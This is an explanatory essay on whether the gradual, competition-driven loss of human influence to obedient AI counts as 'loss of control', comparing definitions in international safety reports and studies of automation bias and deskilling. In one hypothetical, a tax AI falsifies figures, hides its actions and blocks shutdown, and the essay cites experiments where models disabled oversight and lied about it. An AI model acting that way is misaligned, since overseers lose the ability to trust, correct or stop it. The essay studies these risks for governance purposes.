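# Does the gradual loss of human influence to AI count as loss of control when no AI system is misaligned?

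## The question and the terms it needs

In AI safety, the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, "loss of control" usually refers to the worry that people might become unable to direct or stop the AI systems they have built. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by ninety-six experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, traces this worry to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, in the early days of computer science. People usually imagine a machine that works against its makers. Some researchers have since described a slower route, in which firms and governments hand over one decision after another to AI because their rivals do, and people end up with little say over how their society runs even though every system follows its instructions. Experts and official reports disagree about whether this is also loss of control.

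### Two cases

In a hypothetical country, the banks, the tax authority and the ministries start to use AI systems for decisions that managers and officials used to make. The banks' systems decide who gets a loan and on what terms. The tax authority's system chooses which returns to audit and sets the assessments. The ministries' systems draft budgets, choose suppliers and allocate staff. All these systems follow their instructions and hide nothing, and every institution can still formally override them. A credit committee can reverse any loan decision, the head of the tax authority can suspend its system with a signature, and a minister can insist on the old procedure.

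In the early years people occasionally use the overrides, but doing so is expensive. A bank that sends applications back to its committee takes three days to answer while its competitors take seconds, so it loses good borrowers. Companies prepare their tax returns with AI, so every month of purely human auditing costs the tax authority revenue. A ministry that plans by hand brings a weaker case to the budget round than one that plans with AI. So the overrides fall out of use. The people who knew how to do the work retire, and nobody trains replacements. After twenty years every override still formally exists, but no institution can afford to use it. A new government that has promised more lending in poor districts finds that nobody left in the ministries can work out how to achieve it without a fall in revenue too large for the budget to absorb.

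The country is invented, but the competitive pressure on its banks is taken from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that companies that keep strict human oversight of AI will probably lose out to companies that give it up.

A second version of the example is the same except that, in the first year, the tax authority's system has picked up a goal that nobody gave it. It reports false figures, conceals what it is doing from the staff who monitor it, and blocks them when they try to shut it down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this kind of behaviour as something a system with its own goal might do. Laboratory experiments provide a weak precedent. When researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it at all costs, some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it.

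Almost everyone would readily call the second case loss of control if nobody can regain control of the tax system. Does the term also cover the first case, in which the banks and ministries are obedient?

### The vocabulary

Many of the systems in the example are *AI agents*. Unlike a simple chatbot, which answers one question at a time, an agent makes a plan, carries it out over many steps, adjusts when something unexpected happens and can pass parts of the job to other agents, with little or no human supervision. A bank's system is an agent if it fetches the applicant's records, sets the interest rate, sends the offer and later decides when to chase a missed payment. To *delegate* a decision is to let an agent or another person make it while remaining responsible for it. *Competitive delegation* means handing decisions to AI to avoid falling behind rivals who do.

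*Oversight* means following what a system does closely enough to notice when it goes wrong, and being able to do something about it. The 2025 report defines control in roughly these terms, as the ability to oversee a system and to adjust or halt it when it misbehaves. Oversight can lapse without anyone deciding to end it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort or when they already had a favourable view of AI. Psychologists call this kind of over-reliance automation bias.

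*Misalignment* is a system's tendency to act against someone's intentions. In a small example, researchers trained a video game agent to pick up a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, which nobody had intended. In larger cases one has to ask whose intentions count. The *International AI Safety Report* allows for those of developers, operators, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on context. The example of the banks and ministries is free of misalignment only in the sense that no system acts against the intentions of its developer or of the institution that uses it. This leaves open the harder question of whether the systems also fit the intentions of the society around them.

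The same report distinguishes two kinds of loss of control, and several later writers have adopted the distinction. In *active loss of control*, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, either because someone designed or instructed them to, or because they are misaligned. In *passive loss of control*, people stop exercising meaningful oversight although no system works against it. The decisions may have become too fast or complicated to follow, people may simply trust them, or competition may push an institution to delegate more than it would like. The concealing tax system is an active case, and the banks and ministries are a passive one.

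Using the phrase "passive loss of control" does not by itself concede that passive cases count as loss of control, even though the phrase contains the disputed words. The 2025 report notes that the field has no standard terminology, and after distinguishing passive from active cases, it discusses only the active ones.

*Structural disempowerment* is a more neutral name for what happens to the country as a whole. It is a lasting fall in people's power to shape outcomes, caused by many separate decisions to rely on AI rather than by any AI system pursuing a contrary goal. It is broader than passive loss of control, which can happen in a single institution. A hospital that stops checking its scheduling software has let its oversight lapse, but it can start checking again the next month, and the rest of the country is little changed. Structural disempowerment requires many such lapses in institutions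 that depend on one another, and it does not end when one of them resumes its oversight.

Two definitions of loss of control are in use. The *narrow definition* covers only cases where AI systems undermine or escape control, while the *inclusive definition* also covers structural disempowerment. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, applies the term to a dependence on AI that grows through small decisions, each of which looks sensible at the time. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) likewise treats gradual disempowerment as a slow form of loss of control. However, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, leave human disempowerment out of their classification of loss of control because they consider it too uncertain.

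The word "control" also needs a definition. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even people who write at length about losing control seldom begin by explaining what control is. They define being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense comes in degrees, and it always belongs to someone in particular.

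Every institution in the country has *nominal control*, the formal right to override its system or switch it off. But after twenty years it lacks *effective control*, the practical ability to change what happens without unacceptable harm. The head of the tax authority, for example, can still sign the form to stop its system, but doing so would also stop the revenue.

"Bearable" is a vague word, and the answer also depends on who is acting. A single bank that slows down loses its customers to the others. A law that made every bank slow down would prevent that loss, provided people could still draft and enforce it without the systems it was meant to restrain. So each institution could lack effective control while the country as a whole retains some, though the example doesn't show how much.

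### Three questions that are easy to run together

People who disagree about the banks and ministries may disagree about whether anything like that example will happen, which is an *empirical question*. The answer depends on how capable AI systems become, how quickly institutions adopt them, how hard those institutions compete and whether governments step in. Kulveit and colleagues think the risk is substantial. A sceptic could point out that regulators have long made banks hold costly capital reserves that few would hold voluntarily, and could ask why requiring banks to keep human loan officers would be so different.

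They may instead be arguing about whether it would be bad, which is a *value question*. The loans might be fairer than the old committee's, and the tax assessments more accurate. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version of disempowerment in which people stay wealthy, and may grow wealthier, while their part in economic decisions shrinks. They consider this an enormous loss because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends it chose. Someone who cares mostly about living standards could accept every step of the forecast without sharing that alarm.

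Whether to call the outcome loss of control is a *conceptual question*, and no discovery about the banks will settle it alone. Suppose that Ines, who audits government accounts, and Tomas, who tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, discuss the example. They agree about what the banks will be doing in year twelve. They also agree that something like the example has a one in four chance of happening in their lifetimes, that it would be a disaster for self-government, and that they would give up a good deal of economic growth to prevent it. Ines calls it loss of control because the people used to be able to steer their country and now they can't. Tomas doesn't, because every one of the AI systems would stop if somebody pressed the button, and he wants to keep the term for systems that would not.

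The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), describes a dispute as verbal when, intuitively, the parties agree on the relevant facts and disagree only about the language used to describe them. He opens with an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps to the far side, always facing him. The dispute is over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but he never gets behind it. People who accept both facts can disagree only about what "go round" means.

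Ines and Tomas are in much the same position, but only because the example stipulates that they agree on everything else. In real disputes, people often don't. Someone who denies that the case of the banks and ministries is loss of control may also think the whole scenario is far-fetched, and arguing about the word then hides their disagreement about what is likely to happen. A simple check is for both sides to stop using the phrase for a while and see whether they still disagree.

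Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, offer some evidence on the sources of disagreement about AI risk. They used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and impacts from episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, beliefs about causes, definitions and values. (The first three belong to the empirical question.) Then they paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the root of each disagreement. On existential risk, beliefs about causes made up about 40 percent of the roots and forecasts about 26 percent. Facts and values made up most of the rest, and definitions only about 4 percent.

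The conceptual question can still matter, because the study's method pairs people who reach opposite conclusions about how dangerous AI is. Ines and Tomas are equally worried, so they would never have formed a pair. The study also found that speakers left about 40 percent of their definitional premises unstated, as though these were obvious. Sorting disagreements by type is also useful because different types need different remedies. Evidence can shift a forecast over time, research can narrow a dispute about causes, and a difference over definitions calls for translation between the two vocabularies.

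### Why anyone should care about the label

The definition of "loss of control" affects the probabilities that experts report and the evidence that reviews cover, even though it changes nothing inside the imagined country. A survey that asks Ines and Tomas for the chance of "loss of control" may well record two different numbers, although they expect the same future. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) covers only unintended active loss of control by systems that seek power, because a system that resists correction is much harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. That scope is reasonable, but it excludes the banks and ministries from the findings, however strong the evidence for them was.

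The term also carries legal duties. Under California's SB 53, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarised the bill, developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. One kind of critical safety incident is loss of control of such a model that causes death or bodily injury. Suppose a man dies after an automated decision cuts off his benefits, and the ministry had an override it could not realistically use. Whether the developer must report the death depends in part on what "loss of control" covers. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code through which developers can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act, lists loss of control as one of four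 risks that signatories must assess and mitigate.

The label also affects which research gets funded. A House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate describes two lines of work on preventing loss of control at the UK's AI Security Institute. One team designs ways to stop AI systems from undermining human control, and the other funds research into making systems follow human intentions. Both would help with the tax system that conceals its actions, but they would do little about the banks, whose systems already follow human intentions.

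Stix and colleagues warn that the lack of an agreed meaning for "loss of control" can lead to false alarms over events that fall short of it, which would make people sceptical of real cases, and can also lead governments to overlook early warning signs.

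## How people could lose influence while AI systems follow instructions

The banks and ministries of the invented country stopped using their overrides because using them would have made each one slower than its rivals. Competition explains each bank's choice, but not why voters, taxpayers and customers, who vastly outnumber bank managers, would be unable to reverse the result. To explain that, Kulveit and colleagues argue that people influence large institutions mainly because those institutions need them, and that AI could end that need.

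### What institutions need people for

In this account, people keep economies and governments roughly in line with their wishes partly by deliberate action, as when they vote, strike or boycott a company. But much of their influence works without anyone intending it. Firms need staff and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so both have reason to keep those people healthy, educated and fairly cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than the deliberate kind of influence, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it. (For the same reason, the claim is hard to test.)

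People influence the economy by spending what they earn. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and pay for work has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. Farmers, hauliers and baristas supply coffee because customers pay for it, and customers get most of that money from their own jobs. If AI does those jobs more cheaply, the income goes elsewhere, and the customers lose their say over what shops stock. This change can reinforce itself. Students who expect AI to take over auditing will study something else, which makes human auditors scarce and gives firms another reason to buy the software. Employers also have to make payroll contributions and meet safety rules for human workers, while few comparable costs apply to AI.

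Governments depend on people in a similar way. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive partly because they relied on their citizens for taxes and military service. They cite "rentier states", which live off oil or similar income, as examples of what happens when that reliance is weak. Suppose, for illustration, that taxes on wages bring in 60 of every 100 units of a government's revenue. A general strike then threatens more than half its income. If wage taxes later bring in only 10 units and taxes on automated firms bring in 90, the same strike threatens only a tenth, even though workers still have the right to strike. Soldiers and police can also check a government by refusing to fire on a crowd, but a government with automated security forces would no longer need their consent.

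The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas and customs have always depended on people to pass them on, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems can write, select and pass on cultural material, an idea could spread because machines reproduce it easily, even if it harms people. The paper's early example is "Sydney", an erratic and sometimes hostile personality that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models, some of which adopt the same manner after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the actual harm was small.

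Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy institution, such as a democratic state, may not be able to correct a failing one, such as an automated economy, because influence between institutions can run in any direction. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to win favourable policy and attitudes, and automated firms could do the same. Intervention can also shift people's loss of influence from one institution to another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people keep their purchasing power, but they now depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depends on them for revenue. The economy, the culture and the state also have the same incentive to replace people at the same time, so there may be no healthy institution available to help.

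The outcome could be mild or severe. In the mild version, people live well but have little say. This requires only that their bargaining power shrinks and that nothing equally strong replaces it. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities, and the paper treats extinction as a possible end. This version needs the much stronger assumptions that the economy stops serving people's basic needs and that every political remedy fails.

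### A game with two lenders

A small game shows how *competitive delegation* works. Alder and Birch are two lenders of the same size. Each can have loan officers review its AI system's proposals or let the system decide alone. The numbers are invented yearly profits, with Alder's listed first.

| | Birch keeps review | Birch delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder keeps review** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Alder delegates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

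If only one lender delegates, it answers applicants faster and wins the best of them, so it earns 4 and its rival earns 1. If both delegate, neither is faster than the other. Competition eliminates their savings, and they bear the cost of mistakes that a loan officer would have caught, so each earns 2.

Alder's manager doesn't know what Birch will do, but Alder earns 1 more by delegating either way. If Birch keeps review, Alder earns 4 by delegating and 3 by reviewing. If Birch delegates, Alder earns 2 by delegating and 1 by reviewing. Birch's manager reasons the same way, so both delegate and earn 2 each, although they would each earn 3 if both kept review. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even though both AI systems do exactly what their owners ask.

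Real lenders have regulators, and a fine of 1.5 for delegating would cut the payoffs from delegating from 4 to 2.5 and from 2 to 0.5. Review would then pay better whatever the rival did. Any fine above 1 is enough if the regulator catches every offender. If it catches half, the fine has to exceed 2.

Real lenders also face this choice every year. Suppose each promises to keep review as long as the other does, and to delegate permanently if the other breaks the promise. Let *δ* be the weight a lender gives to next year's profit compared with this year's. A lender that keeps the promise earns 3 every year, which is worth 3/(1 − *δ*) in total. A lender that breaks it earns 4 this year and 2 in every later year, which is worth 4 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Both lenders do at least as well by keeping the promise if *δ* is at least 1/2, so a lender with *δ* = 0.9 easily meets the condition.

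But as AI improves and unreviewed mistakes become rarer, mutual delegation hurts the lenders less, so the threat of it deters them less. If both lenders would earn 2.9 after delegating, *δ* has to be at least 1/(4 − 2.9), or about 0.91, and the lender with *δ* = 0.9 now breaks its word. The promise also works only if each lender can see what the other is doing, and an outsider can't easily tell a loan officer who reads the file from one who only clicks "approve".

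Some customers may prefer a human reviewer and pay for one. Suppose these customers add 1.5 to the earnings of a lender that is alone in offering human review. That lender then earns 2.5 instead of 1, which is more than the 2 it would earn if it also delegated. If its rival offers review, a lender still earns more by delegating (4) than by reviewing (3). The stable result is that one lender reviews and the other delegates, so human review survives in only part of the market.

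The table also leaves out everyone except the lenders. If AI became so good that mutual delegation gave each lender a payoff of 5, the managers would no longer face a dilemma, and neither would want a rule against delegating. Borrowers, employees and voters could still lose influence, because the lenders would need fewer of them. The game explains why firms may delegate more than they would like, but structural disempowerment could also happen even if every firm were pleased with the result.

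### Related accounts of the process

The idea that AI could do great harm without a malicious user or a faulty machine is older than *Gradual Disempowerment*. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to the habit of sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, such as the criminal who used the system or the engineer who built it badly. They proposed adding *structural risk*, which arises from the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions. Their historical illustration is the European railway network before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one reading this helped to bring on a war although the trains ran as designed. (They note that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.)

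Their other example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' vehicles, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but a better one would not have removed that pressure.

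Zwetsloot and Dafoe also offer a useful test, by which a risk is structural to the extent that it would stay about the same if any single person or firm behaved differently. The case of Alder and Birch meets this test, since a scrupulous manager at Alder would only lose the market to Birch. However, "structural" describes a risk's cause, and structural causes can have many results. Their leading example is AI that makes nuclear missiles easier to find, which might lead a frightened government to strike first. That would be a structural catastrophe, but it could be over within hours and need not involve anyone's slow loss of influence.

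The AI researcher Andrew Critch described one path to such a loss in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, companies buy software to help managers and then find that it can do most of the managing. Firms that automate less fall behind. The most automated firms in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, forming a "production web" that no longer needs outside input. Goods become very cheap, which leaves courts without grounds to intervene, because competition law focuses on harm to consumers and the consumers are doing well. Board members can't tell whether the companies still serve people or only keep them content. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them, and production eventually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen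 that people need.

Critch then retells the story with the order changed. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate instead of being bypassed, and governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules then boom, while stricter ones relax their rules or lose importance. The ending stays the same. Critch calls this kind of process a *robust agent-agnostic process*, one that tends to reach its outcome no matter who carries out each step. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant, which will get there even if the person in front changes or somebody wanders off briefly. Critch concludes that correcting or shutting down one company's AI may achieve little, and that people also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

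That adds to the idea of structural risk by explaining why a series of sensible local repairs might fail. But the evidence for it consists of stories that Critch wrote to end in the same way, so they can illustrate a robust process but can't establish that one exists. The stories also describe the companies' true objectives as opaque products of training, so the systems may not be following instructions at all.

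A short passage in *Superintelligence Strategy*, headed "Erosion of Control", focuses on how hard it would be to stop relying on AI. It compares AI with the power grid, which a country could in principle switch off, but only with immense damage. As AI systems take over supply chains and whole departments, people lose the skills they would need to take the work back, so switching the systems off would do more harm. Likewise, a government that removed AI from its military would expose itself to attack, so it keeps the systems even if it would rather not, and its control is nominal rather than effective. The passage offers no data and doesn't discuss what might slow the process down. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance at more length and try to explain why the state or public opinion wouldn't intervene, which is their main advance on all these accounts.

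### What researchers have measured so far

Nobody has observed a society going through the whole process, but studies of individuals who use AI provide evidence about the early stages.

The largest such study is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with the AI's, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude models read and rate the conversations. On a test set, more than 95 percent of the AI ratings fell within one severity level of a human rating.

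Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Typically the user voiced a suspicion or a grand idea and the AI emphatically agreed. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1 percent of those about software, by far the largest topic. These figures measure potential harm, because transcripts seldom show what the user did next. The researchers found signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048 percent of conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. They think both figures are probably too low, because users who regret taking a chatbot's advice don't always return to say so.

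Two further findings are more suggestive. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. The models changed during that year, and the people who left ratings may have changed too. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval dropped well below average only where users had visibly acted on the AI's suggestions and regretted it. People may therefore choose to hand over judgement because it feels helpful at the time, even when no competitor is forcing them to.

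The study by Sharma and colleagues provides little evidence about structural disempowerment, mainly because of how it defines disempowerment. They count people as disempowered if they misperceive their situation or act against their own values. Someone with accurate beliefs and authentic values who has lost all bargaining power at work would not count. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the process in *Gradual Disempowerment* as more permanent, structural and pervasive. They do suggest a link between the two, though their data can't test it. If teams of people and AI produce work that no longer reflects the people's values, and those teams outcompete people working alone, the economy could drift away from people's values even before AI replaces anyone.

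Studies of *automation bias* test whether a human reviewer is a real check on a machine. In *Bias in the Loop*, an experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers read tables from company reports and judge whether an emissions figure, supposedly extracted by AI, was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures, so they knew which were wrong. Half the workers only had to mark an error, and the rest also had to type in the right number.

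The extra typing discouraged both valid and mistaken corrections, so overall accuracy was no worse (68 percent against 66). The type of mistake mattered much more. Workers caught 82 percent of spelling-type errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. A small bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference. If anything like this holds for loan files, a reviewer will catch most typing mistakes but miss most errors in reasoning.

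Professionals may be less prone to automation bias than online workers with no stake in the answer. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of the bias when experts worked on the kind of task they do in their jobs, and four studies of that sort found none. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong advice led medical experts to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 percent, while good advice led them to correct a wrong one in 29. Time pressure did not change how often experts abandoned correct judgements, but it made the resulting errors worse.

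People can also trust AI advice too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public, and in both groups participants rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. This is evidence against the view that the public defers to any machine. But employers have a reason to take decisions away from staff who keep overruling good advice.

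People could also lose influence by losing skills, because the power to override an AI system is useless if nobody can do the work without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps in the bowel. They compared examinations the doctors did without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those from the three months after, 1,443 examinations in total. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The margin of error on that 6-point drop is wide (1.6 to 10.5 points). The drop persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the study can't rule out that other changes over those months caused it.

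A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI and 27.2 percent after its removal, a difference that chance could easily explain. Less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but once it was removed, their adjusted results were no better or worse than before. The Polish and Norwegian studies, both of which involved Yuichi Mori, used different measures, and the Norwegian one was too small to rule out a modest decline. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study and calls it an early signal,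 so the 6-point drop is not an established effect of AI.

Even a large and certain loss of skill among doctors would not show whether patients, voters or health ministries had lost influence. Researchers would need other measurements to see the process across a society. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major company decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation. The studies of users and doctors measure none of these. For now, the evidence about individuals makes some early steps plausible, while the later steps rest on argument and historical analogy.

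### Doubts about the mechanism

Kulveit and colleagues, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, argue that AI may compete with people across nearly all thinking work, whereas earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones. This is their reply to an economist who might doubt that AI will end the need for human work because people who lost jobs to earlier machines moved into others. They add a simplified model in which wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. If that model is right, we could not predict later wages from good wages in the early years.

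The reply is weaker for jobs in which people want a human. Parents may prefer a human teacher, and patients a human nurse, however capable the AI alternative is. Those jobs could last, but they might not give people much influence. A strike by nurses would hurt patients but put little pressure on a government funded by taxes on automated firms. Parents and patients would also need an income to pay these workers.

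Ownership looks like a stronger safeguard, because people who own the AI companies also own the profits, and loyal systems will pay them out on request. Kulveit and colleagues accept that owners could stay wealthy for a long time, but doubt that their wealth would keep giving them influence. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison is imperfect, since the aristocrats lost power to other people rather than to machines. Ownership is also very uneven, so even if it works as a safeguard, it protects shareholders more than it protects the public.

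The dispute about ownership depends partly on how much growth a company gives up by staying responsive to its owners, which nobody knows. Suppose a company that never consults anyone grows at 10 percent a year. A rival that starts at the same size, consults its owners and grows at 9 percent will still be 63 percent as large after fifty years. If consultation cuts the rival's growth to 5 percent, it will be a tenth as large. Human owners therefore remain important for generations if consultation slows growth only slightly, but if it slows growth a lot, they soon have to choose between controlling their companies and keeping them large enough to matter.

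People who have lost their jobs can still vote. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to decide less, because politicians would rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and even what existing law means. A government that no longer needed its citizens would also risk less by ignoring them, and automated policing could stop protests before they grew. Politicians court pensioners, who do little paid work, but pensioners live in states that still need everybody else, so their example doesn't settle whether people would keep their influence if the state needed none of them. Norway is a harder case for the theory that governments ignore citizens they don't need, because it was a democracy before it found oil, and oil wealth has not made it less democratic. A defender of the theory could answer that Norway still depends on its people's work and taxes. The evidence from oil states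 therefore leaves it unclear whether established democratic institutions could survive without that dependence.

Finally, governments could pass laws that require human oversight of important decisions, tax AI profits or forbid AI systems to own property. Kulveit and colleagues propose all three but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that adopts such rules alone may fall behind countries that don't. Zwetsloot and Dafoe are more hopeful. They observe that legislatures and courts often change incentives within a country through regulation and liability, and that the usual obstacle is regulators' lack of money and expertise. Changing incentives between countries is harder, but rival states did agree on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and on the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

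Those treaties restricted particular weapons and chemicals. A rule against excessive delegation would apply to most of the economy, and an inspector would have to judge whether the people who sign off on decisions really make them. People would therefore probably evade it more than they evaded the limits on missiles or refrigerants. Regulation might still work, since a rule could start with a few decisions that are easy to inspect, such as court judgments or the use of weapons.

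## What published definitions of loss of control include

Many official documents on AI risk list loss of control among the things to prevent, so a regulator who wanted to limit delegation to AI might start with them. The documents differ on whether loss of control includes delegation by banks and ministries. Several define the term broadly enough to include it but then analyse only AI systems that resist their operators.

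This section compares each document with the invented country after twenty years, when its AI systems are obedient but people can't afford to override them. It covers whether the wording of the document's definition fits that country and whether its analysis deals with anything similar.

### Three editions of the international report

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments commissioned a scientific assessment of advanced AI, chaired by Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

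The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) described loss of control as a situation in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents, even when they are clearly doing harm. Since the definition concerns society's control, a bank manager's ability to press an override button doesn't settle the question. An override that nobody can afford to use is also arguably not a meaningful constraint. On this reading, the country meets the definition once the harm is clear, perhaps when the new government finds that it can't get loans into poor districts.

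The definition may not cover this case, for two reasons. First, if parliament could still pass a law that slowed all the banks at once, society could constrain the systems. Second, the same chapter calls an AI system "controllable" when humans can meaningfully determine or constrain its behaviour. Each bank's system does what the bank wants, so it meets that criterion even in a country that can no longer restrain the systems collectively. The definition therefore favours counting the case as loss of control but doesn't settle the question.

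The interim report names pressure to delegate decisions as one cause of loss of control, along with the limits of current techniques for influencing what AI systems do. It mentions economic pressure to automate, over-reliance, and the use of AI agents in government, the armed forces and the courts. Delegation can itself be how people lose control, as with the banks, or it can give a disobedient system the opportunity to escape control. Most of the chapter's evidence concerns disobedience, such as systems that achieve their objectives in unintended ways, and mathematical models in which agents hinder attempts to interfere with them.

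The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* dropped the reference to society and defined loss of control as one or more AI systems coming to operate "outside of anyone's control", with no clear path to regaining it. Taken literally, this definition makes it harder to count the banks and ministries as cases of loss of control, because a credit committee that can still reverse a loan has some control over the system that granted it.

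The 2025 edition follows its general definition with a broader classification. A diagram shows three kinds of loss of control: passive, intended active and unintended active. The text lists competitive pressure among the causes of the passive kind. So the 2025 edition counts the gradual loss of human influence as loss of control even when no AI system is misaligned, although its general definition fits this case awkwardly.

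It then sets passive cases aside because researchers discuss active ones more often. At the end of the chapter, it lists passive cases among the evidence gaps, as scenarios that have had particularly little study. This limited research attention gives no reason to think that passive cases are different in kind from active ones.

(The caption to the diagram also mentions a distinction between sudden, "decisive" scenarios and gradual, "accumulative" ones. That is a separate question. A system could undermine its overseers bit by bit for years, and obedient trading systems could wreck a market in an afternoon.)

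### The change in 2026

In the third edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) moved passive cases from the main text to a footnote. There they limit the chapter on loss of control to active cases, describe passive loss of control in one sentence, and note that the chapter on human autonomy partly discusses similar scenarios.

Some of the wording moved in the other direction. The 2025 edition required that there be no clear path to regaining control, while the 2026 chapter requires that regaining control be "extremely costly or impossible". The glossary keeps the older wording. In the example of the country and its banks, cost is the only obstacle to regaining control, so the new phrase fits that case better than anything in the earlier editions.

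The description of passive loss of control also became broader. In 2025 it covered decisions that people had stopped overseeing, which could happen inside one company. In 2026 it covers the broad adoption of AI, which undermines human control because people rely on AI too much for decisions and other important social functions. This is close to structural disempowerment, but the mechanism is now over-reliance, and the description no longer includes competition. The chapter mentions competition elsewhere, as a reason organisations might spend too little on safeguards.

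The definition of control in the 2026 glossary also changed. It no longer includes oversight, only the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, for instance by adjusting or halting it. A bank that never checks what its AI system does can therefore still be in control, as long as the system responds whenever someone gives it an order.

The 2026 edition's term for what happened to the banks therefore still includes the words "loss of control". But Bengio and colleagues set three conditions for the scenarios they examine: AI systems must be capable of undermining control, they must have a tendency to do so, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. The banks' systems have no such tendency, so the chapter's analysis can't apply to the banks.

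The footnote gives no reason for the restriction, but the structure of the report suggests one. All three editions place loss of control under "risks from malfunctions". The 2026 glossary defines a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended, and the banks' systems work as intended. It defines systemic risks as those that arise from changes in human behaviour, organisations or social structures, so the banks and ministries belong in that category. Passive cases had never fit well in a chapter about malfunctions, which may be why the 2026 edition excludes them.

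If so, the change is weak evidence of how seriously the writers take the scenario. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, were in the 2026 writing group, although the list of names doesn't show who worked on which chapter.

### What falls between the chapters

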